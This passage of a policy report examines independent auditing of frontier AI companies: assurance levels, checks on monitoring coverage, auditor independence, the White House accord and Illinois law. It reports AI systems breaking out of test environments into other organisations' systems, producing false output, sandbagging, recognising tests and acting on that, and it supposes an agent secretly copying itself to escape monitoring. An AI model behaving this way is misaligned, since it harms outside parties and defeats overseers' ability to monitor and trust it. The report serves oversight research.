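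The framework makes developers responsible for the technical protections, which include logins that expire automatically, enclaves, and computers that block exports. Developers and evaluators share responsibility for most of the procedures and all of the contract terms. Before access begins, the two sides should arrange security screening of the evaluator's staff and an assessment of its security. During the work, they should limit access to what the task requires, log and review sessions, and watch for unusual activity. Afterwards, they should close accounts, confirm that access has ended, and destroy data as the contract requires.

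Evaluators would have to report breaches, and they would have to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within an agreed number of hours. In return, the contract could protect good-faith researchers from liability. These terms are sensible, and most are familiar from ordinary cybersecurity.

The framework is weaker on what access evaluators can expect. It deliberately doesn't define "sufficient access", the phrase in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so a developer could adopt every security measure and still offer only AL1. It also doesn't name an independent body to vet auditors. If each developer vets its own, it can reject a critic and call the decision a security matter. A shared clearance that several developers agreed to accept, with reasons for any refusal and a right of appeal, would make this harder. It would also spare small research groups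 a separate check at every company.

### Whether every auditor is a new route for theft

Each additional person with access adds some risk, and the damage from stolen weights would be irreversible. LLaMA leaked after Meta handed over the model itself, which none of these four designs would do, so the unauthorized access to Mythos through a contractor's environment is a better warning. Expiring logins, hardware keys and closer monitoring would address that weakness, though a determined intruder might still get past them.

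Casper and colleagues argue that good safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level AI companies already accept from their own employees. They point out that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a competitor, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. This comparison is persuasive for a small team working on the company's computers, but less so for an outside organization with dozens of clients and weaker security than the company's, because one break-in could expose several companies' secrets.

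The model under test can also cause harm. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests. On October 1, 2026, the institute published an update on recent security changes to its evaluations and the remaining work. Even a well-intentioned government tester with specialist staff can have a test environment that isn't secure enough, so auditors need to contain the model as well as protect their logins.

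Some risks would remain under any of these designs. A patient user could distill a model through permitted queries, a vetted auditor could turn out to be dishonest, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in earlier generations of secure hardware. Developers can reduce these risks further by giving each auditor only the access their audit requires. An auditor testing refusals, for example, doesn't need to see the model's activations.

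Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer shallow audits. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to source code, and gave input and output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. A developer that refuses deeper access should have to say which secret is at risk and why an enclave or a supervised visit wouldn't protect it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used, so that readers don't mistake a chat-window test for an examination of the model's internals.

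## A proposed scale of audit depth, the AI Assurance Levels

A reader who knows what access an auditor had must still decide how far to trust the result. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and more than 30 coauthors published in January 2026, proposes a scale for this, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, while at AAL-4 the auditor allows for the possibility that the company is trying to cheat.

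Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years, until October 2024, partly advising the company on how to prepare for human-like AI. He published the paper as he launched AVERI, the nonprofit that later took part in the Gemini enclave trial. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) quotes him saying that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" about working with outside experts.

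### Why the audit covers the whole company

Most outside tests of frontier AI have examined a single model, often shortly before its release. Brundage and colleagues think such a test can be right about the model and still mislead people about the company. A company has many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who finds the public product well controlled has learned little about the others. The company can also change the product after the audit by loosening a filter or connecting the model to a new tool, without changing the weights. A company with a well-defended public service may also keep its weights on poorly defended internal computers.

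They would therefore have auditors examine the models and the software around them, the company's computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Auditors would check the hardware because unaccounted-for computing power might be running a model they don't know about. They would also examine decision-making because testing a model can't show who has the authority to stop its deployment. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

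The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and harms such as users' emotional dependence on AI. They would leave out slower effects on society, such as people losing skills they no longer practice. Even so, the auditor would see far more secrets than someone testing one model, so precautions against leaks would matter more.

### The four levels

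An AAL-1 audit gives limited assurance. The auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, and can query several versions of it, read its reasoning, and switch some safeguards on and off. The company provides a little non-public information and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditor interviews a few key people but accepts most of what they say without checking it. With this access, the auditor can find an obvious dangerous ability or a glaring inconsistency between the company's policies and its documents, but not a hidden system or deliberate concealment. The conclusions soon go out of date.

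AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months at least and covers company practices as well as one or more systems. Auditors see some of the models' internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, and its full internal argument that a system is safe. They repeat some of the company's own tests, ask staff in several departments whether they follow the written policies, and check that the model under audit is the one in use. They still assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they are better able to catch carelessness than fraud.

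At AAL-3 (high assurance), a lead auditor stays for years, brings in specialists and may look into anything. The auditors have white-box access to every model and follow major training runs and releases as they happen. Someone other than the company pays them, and an oversight body can inspect their work. They should uncover most concealment, provided that their monitoring systems work, nobody tampered with the chips before delivery, and at least one auditor is honest and competent.

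AAL-4, very high assurance, is for readers, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty, who think the company would exploit any chance to cheat. Several separately chosen teams have full access, visit buildings at short notice, and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Tamper-evident logs cover the company's whole infrastructure. A completely new method of evasion might still succeed.

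Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They think the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A company that spends tens of millions of dollars training a single model could afford any of these, so the staff time and the exposure of secrets are more likely to deter it than the price.

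When they wrote, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, though they conceded that some other industries wouldn't call work at this level an audit. They recommended that every frontier developer undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the most advanced ones move up to AAL-2 soon. That group might include, for example, any company that in the past year had built a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. With heavy investment, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but were unsure about both dates.

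Real investigations don't fit the scale neatly. The Hugging Face investigators read OpenAI's internal records, which goes well beyond AAL-1, but they couldn't query the main model, which even an AAL-1 auditor can normally do. A single AAL rating wouldn't show this mix of access, so an audit report should also state how much time and what access the auditors had, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

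Deeper access also helps more with some questions than others. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits of small classifiers for unequal treatment of two groups, and found that extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. But access to the internals was decisive for catching the substituted answers described earlier. An AAL-1 auditor with generous usage limits might therefore measure bias about as well as an AAL-3 auditor, but would be much less likely to notice cheating.

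### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that "our strongest internal model is monitored whenever it acts". The auditor would first have to pin down "monitored", since a program that records everything and alerts nobody would satisfy the literal claim. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, would have evaluators check whether the monitors cover the agent activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behavior, and whether staff review the flags properly. Combining these questions with the general requirements of each level gives something like this:

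| Level | What the auditor would do | What the auditor would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Read the monitoring policy, interview the person in charge, and see whether the monitor flags a few staged misdeeds | Which model is the strongest, and that all its work passes through the monitor |
| AAL-2 | Compare a sample of the model's sessions with the monitoring records, trace alerts to the people who reviewed them, and repeat the company's own tests of the monitor | That the list of sessions is complete and the records are genuine |
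| AAL-3 | Match the company's use of computing power to known, monitored jobs, and receive an automatic warning if anyone changes the monitor | That the accounting and warning systems work and nobody has compromised them |
| AAL-4 | Check records signed by the chips themselves, inspect data centers at short notice, and have separate teams try to run the model unseen | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the auditors |

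The hardest part of the claim to verify is "whenever". Suppose an AAL-2 auditor picks 300 sessions at random and finds that the monitor covered every one. If 1% of all sessions were unmonitored, the chance of drawing 300 monitored ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the monitor misses less than 1% of sessions. But if the model runs 100,000 sessions a day, almost 1,000 of them could still be unmonitored.

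The calculation also applies only to sessions on the company's list. If an agent secretly started a copy of itself on another machine, the copy might never appear on that list, and a larger sample wouldn't help. The AAL-3 auditor has a better chance of finding the copy, because it would use computing power that the auditor couldn't match to any known job.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the AALs as the most expansive audit scope in the literature, but adds that nobody has proposed auditing what the people involved understand, which leaves a gap even at the top level. In this example, reviewers might receive every alert but approve them without understanding what the agent was doing. An auditor could send the reviewers staged alerts and ask them to explain their decisions. This would take fairly few resources and wouldn't have to wait for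 AAL-4.

### What continuous verification would need

A claim about monitoring that was true during the audit could be false a day later. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and that it lapse or go back for review when one of them changes materially. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, like safety culture, once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they occur, and leave the fastest changes to automated monitoring. There is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

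Charnock and colleagues also want continuous assessment by evaluators who work inside the company and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. In practice, this began on a much smaller scale in March 2026, when a single METR employee tested part of Anthropic's monitoring.

Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls embedding auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). This is a fair criticism of AAL-3, which keeps a lead auditor in place for years. Outside payment, several auditors and an oversight body should help, but auditors can still become friends with the employees they work alongside.

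Verification that can withstand deception is harder still, because the auditor has to know that nothing is missing. An employee could switch off one safeguard or carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick and leave hardly a trace. Several technologies might make this kind of omission easier to detect:

- compute accounting, which tracks what the company's chips have been doing so that unexplained work stands out
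- proof of training, which would show how the company used its computing power to produce a particular model
- zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method of proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data
- data diodes, one-way connections that let a little agreed information out of a data center but no commands in

None of these is ready to verify a whole frontier company. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, still take too much computation to use at scale. The enclave trials have reached a commercial model on a single chip, but verifying a company would mean covering every model on every chip. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best. They suggested starting AAL-3 pilots with existing methods, such as intensive vetting of auditors, and proposed rewards for whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. These methods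 could start sooner, though vetting would be hard to extend to many auditors.

They also thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could undermine an audit through very sophisticated scheming. The false output that OpenAI's agents produced in July was too crude to contradict this forecast, but auditors who rely on logs have less time to prepare than the schedule for the higher levels allows.

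### Finding and motivating auditors

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. Few people have that expertise, and AI companies can often pay them more than auditors can. Brundage told Kahn that he would assemble "dream teams" from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities. The paper proposes formal accreditation, with endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity, and extra training for academics, including graduate students.

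Auditors would also need some legal protection. A small audit firm could face a ruinous lawsuit if an honest report caused a company's share price to fall, so it might reasonably refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues would protect good-faith work that follows accepted practices, but would limit that protection so that the developer, the auditor or both would still be liable for harm.

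Companies also need reasons to accept audits. Insurers could require them before selling coverage, investors could ask for them before investing large sums, and governments could make them a condition of buying AI for health or defense. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that market incentives may not be enough, because some developers sell little to businesses and others may gain by cutting corners, so they also discuss legal requirements.

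Demand for audits could also grow too fast. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage warns against auditors turning out many poor audits to meet unrealistic deadlines. This may soon be a practical problem. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026.

AVERI works on standards, tools and pilot projects, and doesn't intend to become a commercial auditor. Some of its staff helped write AEF-1, an early standard for outside evaluations that Brundage calls a "bronze standard". At its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. Its donors include Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives, have also given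 money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free use of their models.

Brundage told Kahn that the employees "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. That is plausible, but some of them may own shares in companies that AVERI's standards would affect. The insurer writes standards that auditors could check, so it stands to benefit from more auditing. There is little sign that donors have softened AVERI's proposals, since no donor provides most of the money and the proposals are considerably stricter than what companies accept today. Donors' influence would be easier to judge if AVERI published the size of each gift.

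### Tests that age and models that notice

Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and that no standard exists for what makes an audit rigorous. If a committee spent three years agreeing on a list of tests, the list would probably be obsolete by the time it was published. Brundage and colleagues would instead have a standard set the goals and let the methods change. For example, it might require auditors to test safeguards under strong attack without specifying the attacks. Auditors could also widen their inquiry when they found something unexpected.

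This is a good answer to aging tests, but it makes the result depend more on the auditor's judgment. A company could look for an auditor with undemanding methods, so the proposal needs someone to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues have in mind a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal.

The second difficulty is that models sometimes recognize a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites tests of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Because the model remarked so often that it was being evaluated, Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intended. Models' answers can also change depending on who seems to be asking. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce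 gave models the same tasks from users with different identities. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognized the user, but newer ones don't.

How much this distorts results is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) describes safety tests of models that control robots. In hazardous tasks where the researchers could read the reasoning, models seemed to suspect a test in 19% of trials that required a single reply and 6% of trials where they acted step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24% of the trials where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But suspicion did not consistently make models safer. In one trial, a model considered refusing to pour a substance, guessed that the evaluation probably required pouring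 it, and went ahead.

Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to use access to a model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. They also want realistic test conditions and a promise from companies not to train on the auditors' questions. These measures are worthwhile, but auditors in the sandbagging experiment described earlier mostly failed to identify the underperforming models, so AAL-2 can require auditors to look for sandbagging without giving them a reliable way to find it.

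They offer a better answer in their case for auditing the whole company. Auditors can read records of what a model did during ordinary work, when it had less reason to suspect a test, and can check whether the company's controls would contain it if it misbehaved. Chiodo similarly argues for sampling a model's behavior when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors will therefore still need staged tests for rare and serious dangers, where a model that recognizes the test could mislead them most.

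Reading the records is a large job. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, recount how the Hugging Face investigators used AI models to read about one week of activity. To do this, they repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise their usage limit, which went from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Auditors who followed a whole company continuously would depend even more on AI models to read the records, and would have to check the models' work too.

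*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) predicts a long cat-and-mouse contest between models and testing methods, and proposes restricting the safety claims drawn from tests a model may have recognized. An auditor at any of the four levels could follow this advice by reporting both how the model behaved in the tests and how often it seemed to recognize them. For newer models that don't show this recognition in their visible reasoning, the auditor would have to say that the true rate is unknown.

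## The White House accord and the hiring of outside auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's new term for AI). Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Each company promised to have an outsider check its safety controls. Until then, evaluators such as METR had mostly negotiated their access with one company at a time.

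### What the companies signed

The accord is one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical threats. The company should also make sure its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
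2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent board committee oversees all of this. The staff who run the controls report to it, as do both sets of auditors, and it makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The words about hacking followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own incidents.

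The external auditor assesses the company's controls rather than its models. This covers more of the company than testing one model would, but an auditor could truthfully report that every control worked as designed even if the controls were too weak for the model.

The accord began as a company's idea. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing, where Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg later discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to the other executives. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

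Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. No developer based outside the United States signed. Zuckerberg called it an accord "that the whole industry could come to", so others may join later. Microsoft had already agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, but that agreement doesn't commit the company to hiring an auditor.

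### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

The accord had no timetable. Trump told reporters that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and on October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead it. The Force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

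On December 3 the Force met the six companies and they agreed on dates. Stan lists five commitments from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's powers and its independence from the staff it checks |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The scope of the contract and the date of the first report |
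| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How many months or years the timeline can cover |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the six share one set of standards or each writes its own |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What evidence the committee will have by then |

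Nobody has set a date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined anything. The deadline for hiring the auditor is also a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. The auditor might spend that month helping to write the standards and later end up judging its own work. The board committee may well hold its first meeting without any findings from the auditor.

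The wording of the commitments varies too. In The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim" to hold the board meeting. The same statement describes the internal team and the auditor as monitoring model safety, which sounds like a continuing job. The September text requires only an assessment of the controls, which a firm could do once. The difference may just be loose drafting, but each company's contract with its auditor will have to specify whether the work is ongoing.

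Reuters did not name any auditors in its account of the meeting, though some companies may already have chosen one. Anthropic might try to count METR, since the accord allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor and METR already has broad access at the company. However, METR takes no payment and has been careful not to describe its past work as auditing.

### What happens if a company misses a date

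The accord carries no penalties. Semafor still described it as nonbinding after the companies had agreed on dates, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies are "really going to be policing each other".

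They would find this difficult because Google can't see whether OpenAI's monitoring works, and under the accord the auditor's report goes to OpenAI's board. A rival would usually learn of a failure when everyone else does, after an incident.

The government has some informal power over the companies. After the export-control directive against Anthropic in June, none of them could be sure of disappointing the administration without consequences. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, and ignoring a public promise about safety might qualify. No one has tested whether the agency would treat a missed deadline that way. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors. Five days later, however, he chose its chairman to help lead the Force.

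### What "independent external auditor" leaves undefined

The clearest criticism of the accord has come from auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. These gaps are real, although Avani Desai has a commercial interest in stricter rules as the head of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance.

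The accord does not yet give auditors a common standard for judging a company's controls. Its layers resemble the way public companies check their accounts, with controls run by management, an internal check, an outside auditor and a committee of directors. But for financial audits, Governance Authority's *Internal Control over Financial Reporting* gives the COSO framework, a widely used set of criteria for internal controls, as a common benchmark. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies under audit will have a large part in writing the standards. Until they do, an auditor may have little to go on except a company's own policies, and a company that followed a lax policy would pass.

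The accord doesn't specify how much access auditors get, either. One auditor might get a chat window and a folder of policies, while another might get the kind of internal code, documentation and interviews that METR and Redwood had when they tested OpenAI's monitoring. Both could write that the controls were working. The accord doesn't refer to the AI Assurance Levels or any other scale of depth, so readers would have to work out from the report itself how deep the audit went.

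Desai describes how this could mislead customers. A developer hires a firm, agrees on a narrow scope and receives a favorable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. An audit of a public chatbot alone, for example, would miss internal agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

That assumes customers see the report. The accord sends it to the board committee and doesn't promise a copy to the government or the public. Directors are useful readers because they can order managers to fix a problem, but they also have a duty to shareholders, who may prefer an early release. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so even independent directors depend on him for their seats. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limits and main findings clearly enough for boards, regulators and customers to use. Companies could publish a summary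 with those three things while keeping security details private, as METR already does with some of its findings.

### When a company chooses and pays its auditor

A company that hires its own auditor usually picks the firm, negotiates the scope, pays the bill and decides whether to renew. This can affect the result even without a bribe. An auditor that reports a serious flaw may lose next year's contract. It will probably keep the contract if it describes the flaw more gently, and any resulting harm may never come to light. The company can also ask several firms for proposals and choose the one that wants to examine the least.

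Financial auditing has the same problem, since companies choose and pay the firms that check their accounts. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning large consulting fees from it. Congress responded in 2002 with rules to protect audits of listed companies. A committee of independent directors, rather than management, must hire the auditor and set its pay. The auditor can't sell many kinds of consulting to the same client, the partners in charge must rotate off after five years, and a separate board inspects audit firms.

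The accord borrows the committee of directors and has it receive the auditor's reports, but does not clearly give it the power to choose the auditor. Adding that power would be easy and would not require a new institution.

Some of the pressures on an AI auditor may be worse than those on a financial auditor. The accord creates only six clients, whereas thousands of companies need financial audits. A small firm that specialized in frontier AI might have only one or two of the six, and losing one could ruin it. A large accounting firm could survive the loss of a safety contract more easily, but it may have more valuable business with the same company. EY, for example, has long audited the accounts of both Meta and Google's parent company. In November EY published advice for directors on the accord, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).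 This is normal business for an accounting firm, but a firm that helped a company design its safety controls shouldn't audit them afterwards.

Financial auditors also sign a public opinion, and investors can sue them if it is badly wrong. An auditor whose report goes only to a board committee has less reputation at stake, because few people would know if it missed something.

### Ways to make the auditor less dependent

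Accreditation is the most popular remedy among audit firms. An independent body would check that a firm was competent and impartial, and could withdraw its approval after poor work. Desai recommends accreditation "where appropriate", and wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria and accept outside quality reviews. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also asks for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less work.

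Both firms would profit from rules that kept cheaper competitors out. They are probably right that price competition would otherwise favor shallow audits, but the effect of such rules depends heavily on who writes the entry requirements. A test of accounting procedure could exclude METR, which has produced some of the most revealing findings about these companies. Desai acknowledges that audits need both people who understand how models behave and people who know how to examine a company's controls, and that neither background is enough for every part of an audit, which suggests accrediting mixed teams.

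Desai also cites a joint service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, the insurer that helps fund AVERI. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's data controls, with technical tests of AI agents that auditors repeat every quarter. Quarterly tests make sense because the products change quickly. But the service covers agents that businesses use, and a frontier developer's unreleased models raise harder questions about what the auditor can see.

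Accreditation would improve the auditors without changing who pays them. Three further remedies, familiar from debates about other kinds of auditing, would more directly reduce the company's power over its auditor.

Under rotation, a company would have to change auditors every few years. A firm that knew it would be replaced would have less reason to please the client, and its successor might discover what it had missed. However, each new team would need months to learn the company's systems, and more people would know its secrets. There may also be too few qualified firms for rotation to make much difference, since the six companies would be hiring the same few in turn.

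A neutral body could instead assign auditors from an accredited list, so that an audit firm couldn't win work by promising to be lenient. Companies could fairly object to some assignments, for example if the auditor also worked closely with a competitor, but they should have to give the assigning body their reasons. The administration would be an awkward choice to assign auditors because it wants American companies to stay ahead.

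Under pooled funding, the companies would pay into a common fund, which would pay every auditor at set rates. No single company could then threaten to withhold an auditor's fee. But if membership were voluntary, a company could still leave the pool after a bad report, so the fund would need commitments lasting several years. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so covering one audit a year at each of the six companies would require at least $6 million a year.

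Some experimental evidence supports combining the last two. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial in which some factories received randomly assigned auditors. These auditors were paid from a central pool, and other inspectors sometimes rechecked their readings. The assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

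The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one helped. Rechecking a pollution reading is also far easier than rechecking a judgment that a company's monitoring is good enough. Still, the results give strong reason to doubt that professional pride is enough to keep a client-paid auditor honest. The accord includes none of these remedies, but the six companies could adopt assignment and pooled funding without waiting for Congress.

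### The case for signing first

The accord's main advantage is that it takes less time than a law requiring audits would. Zuckerberg reportedly had the idea about a week before the signing, and if the companies keep to the schedule, they will all have hired auditors within 13 weeks of it. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress remains at an impasse and Trump continues to oppose federal legislation.

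It also helps that competitors moved together. Musk, who has sued OpenAI, signed the same document as its president. A company that accepts an audit alone bears the cost, possible delays and any embarrassing findings while its rivals carry on. Specifying standards, access and publication would probably have made the text take much longer to negotiate and attract fewer signatures. The drafters got broad agreement by postponing the hardest questions, which is defensible if someone does return to them.

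It is harder to tell how much the companies will do differently. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps, or had promised to. The accord may matter most at xAI and Nvidia, which did not take part in METR's joint pilot earlier in the year. Even at the other companies, employees who want outside scrutiny can now cite a dated public promise.

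Academics had mixed reactions to the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it is meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

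The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and committed to the steps whether or not that happens. A company that has already paid for an audit has less to lose from a law requiring its competitors to do the same. But a voluntary accord can make legislation seem less urgent, and on the day of the signing Trump promised that the government would not limit AI's development. If the companies publish their first audits, legislators can see which terms worked and which an audit firm could satisfy without a careful examination. If only the boards see the reports, legislators will have to rely on the companies' own accounts of how well the auditing went.

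## Laws that require audits or give regulators access

On July 6, 2026, almost three months before the six companies signed the White House accord, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. California and New York already had laws on frontier AI, but these rely on what developers publish and report about themselves. In the European Union, the Commission can demand access to a model and examine it.

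### The audit that Illinois requires

SB 315 applies to a developer that has used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the law covers such developers wherever they are based, as long as people in Illinois can use their models. It also cites projections that the number of models above the threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Because the threshold measures computing power rather than ability, a company that learned to train more efficiently could build a leading model that fell below it, and the audit wouldn't have to cover that model.

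From January 1, 2028, each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must also explain how the developer protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of models it uses internally.

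The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with these requirements and explains any material departures from them. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real authority.

However, SB 315 mostly requires a company to describe its approach to each subject, without setting a minimum standard for it. A company that made easy promises and kept them could get a favorable report, as it could under the accord.

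The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid taking notes, making copies or removing anything. These rules write the supervised visit described earlier into law, and they should address most worries about leaks. It is less clear whether the right to "materials" allows the auditor to query a model or interview staff, both of which would be needed to check whether a monitoring system works. The act also has no procedure for settling disagreements over access.

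The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, such as shares, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety and must list any conflicts of interest in the report. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as under the accord. The Illinois General Assembly also didn't require rotation or explicitly ban consulting for the same client, both of which Congress did for financial auditors after Enron.

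Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it has to explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted version, so the auditor may be the only outsider who knows whether the redactions were fair. The act could have let a state official with suitable security training read the full report at the company's offices, on the same terms as the auditor.

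### Published frameworks in California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027.

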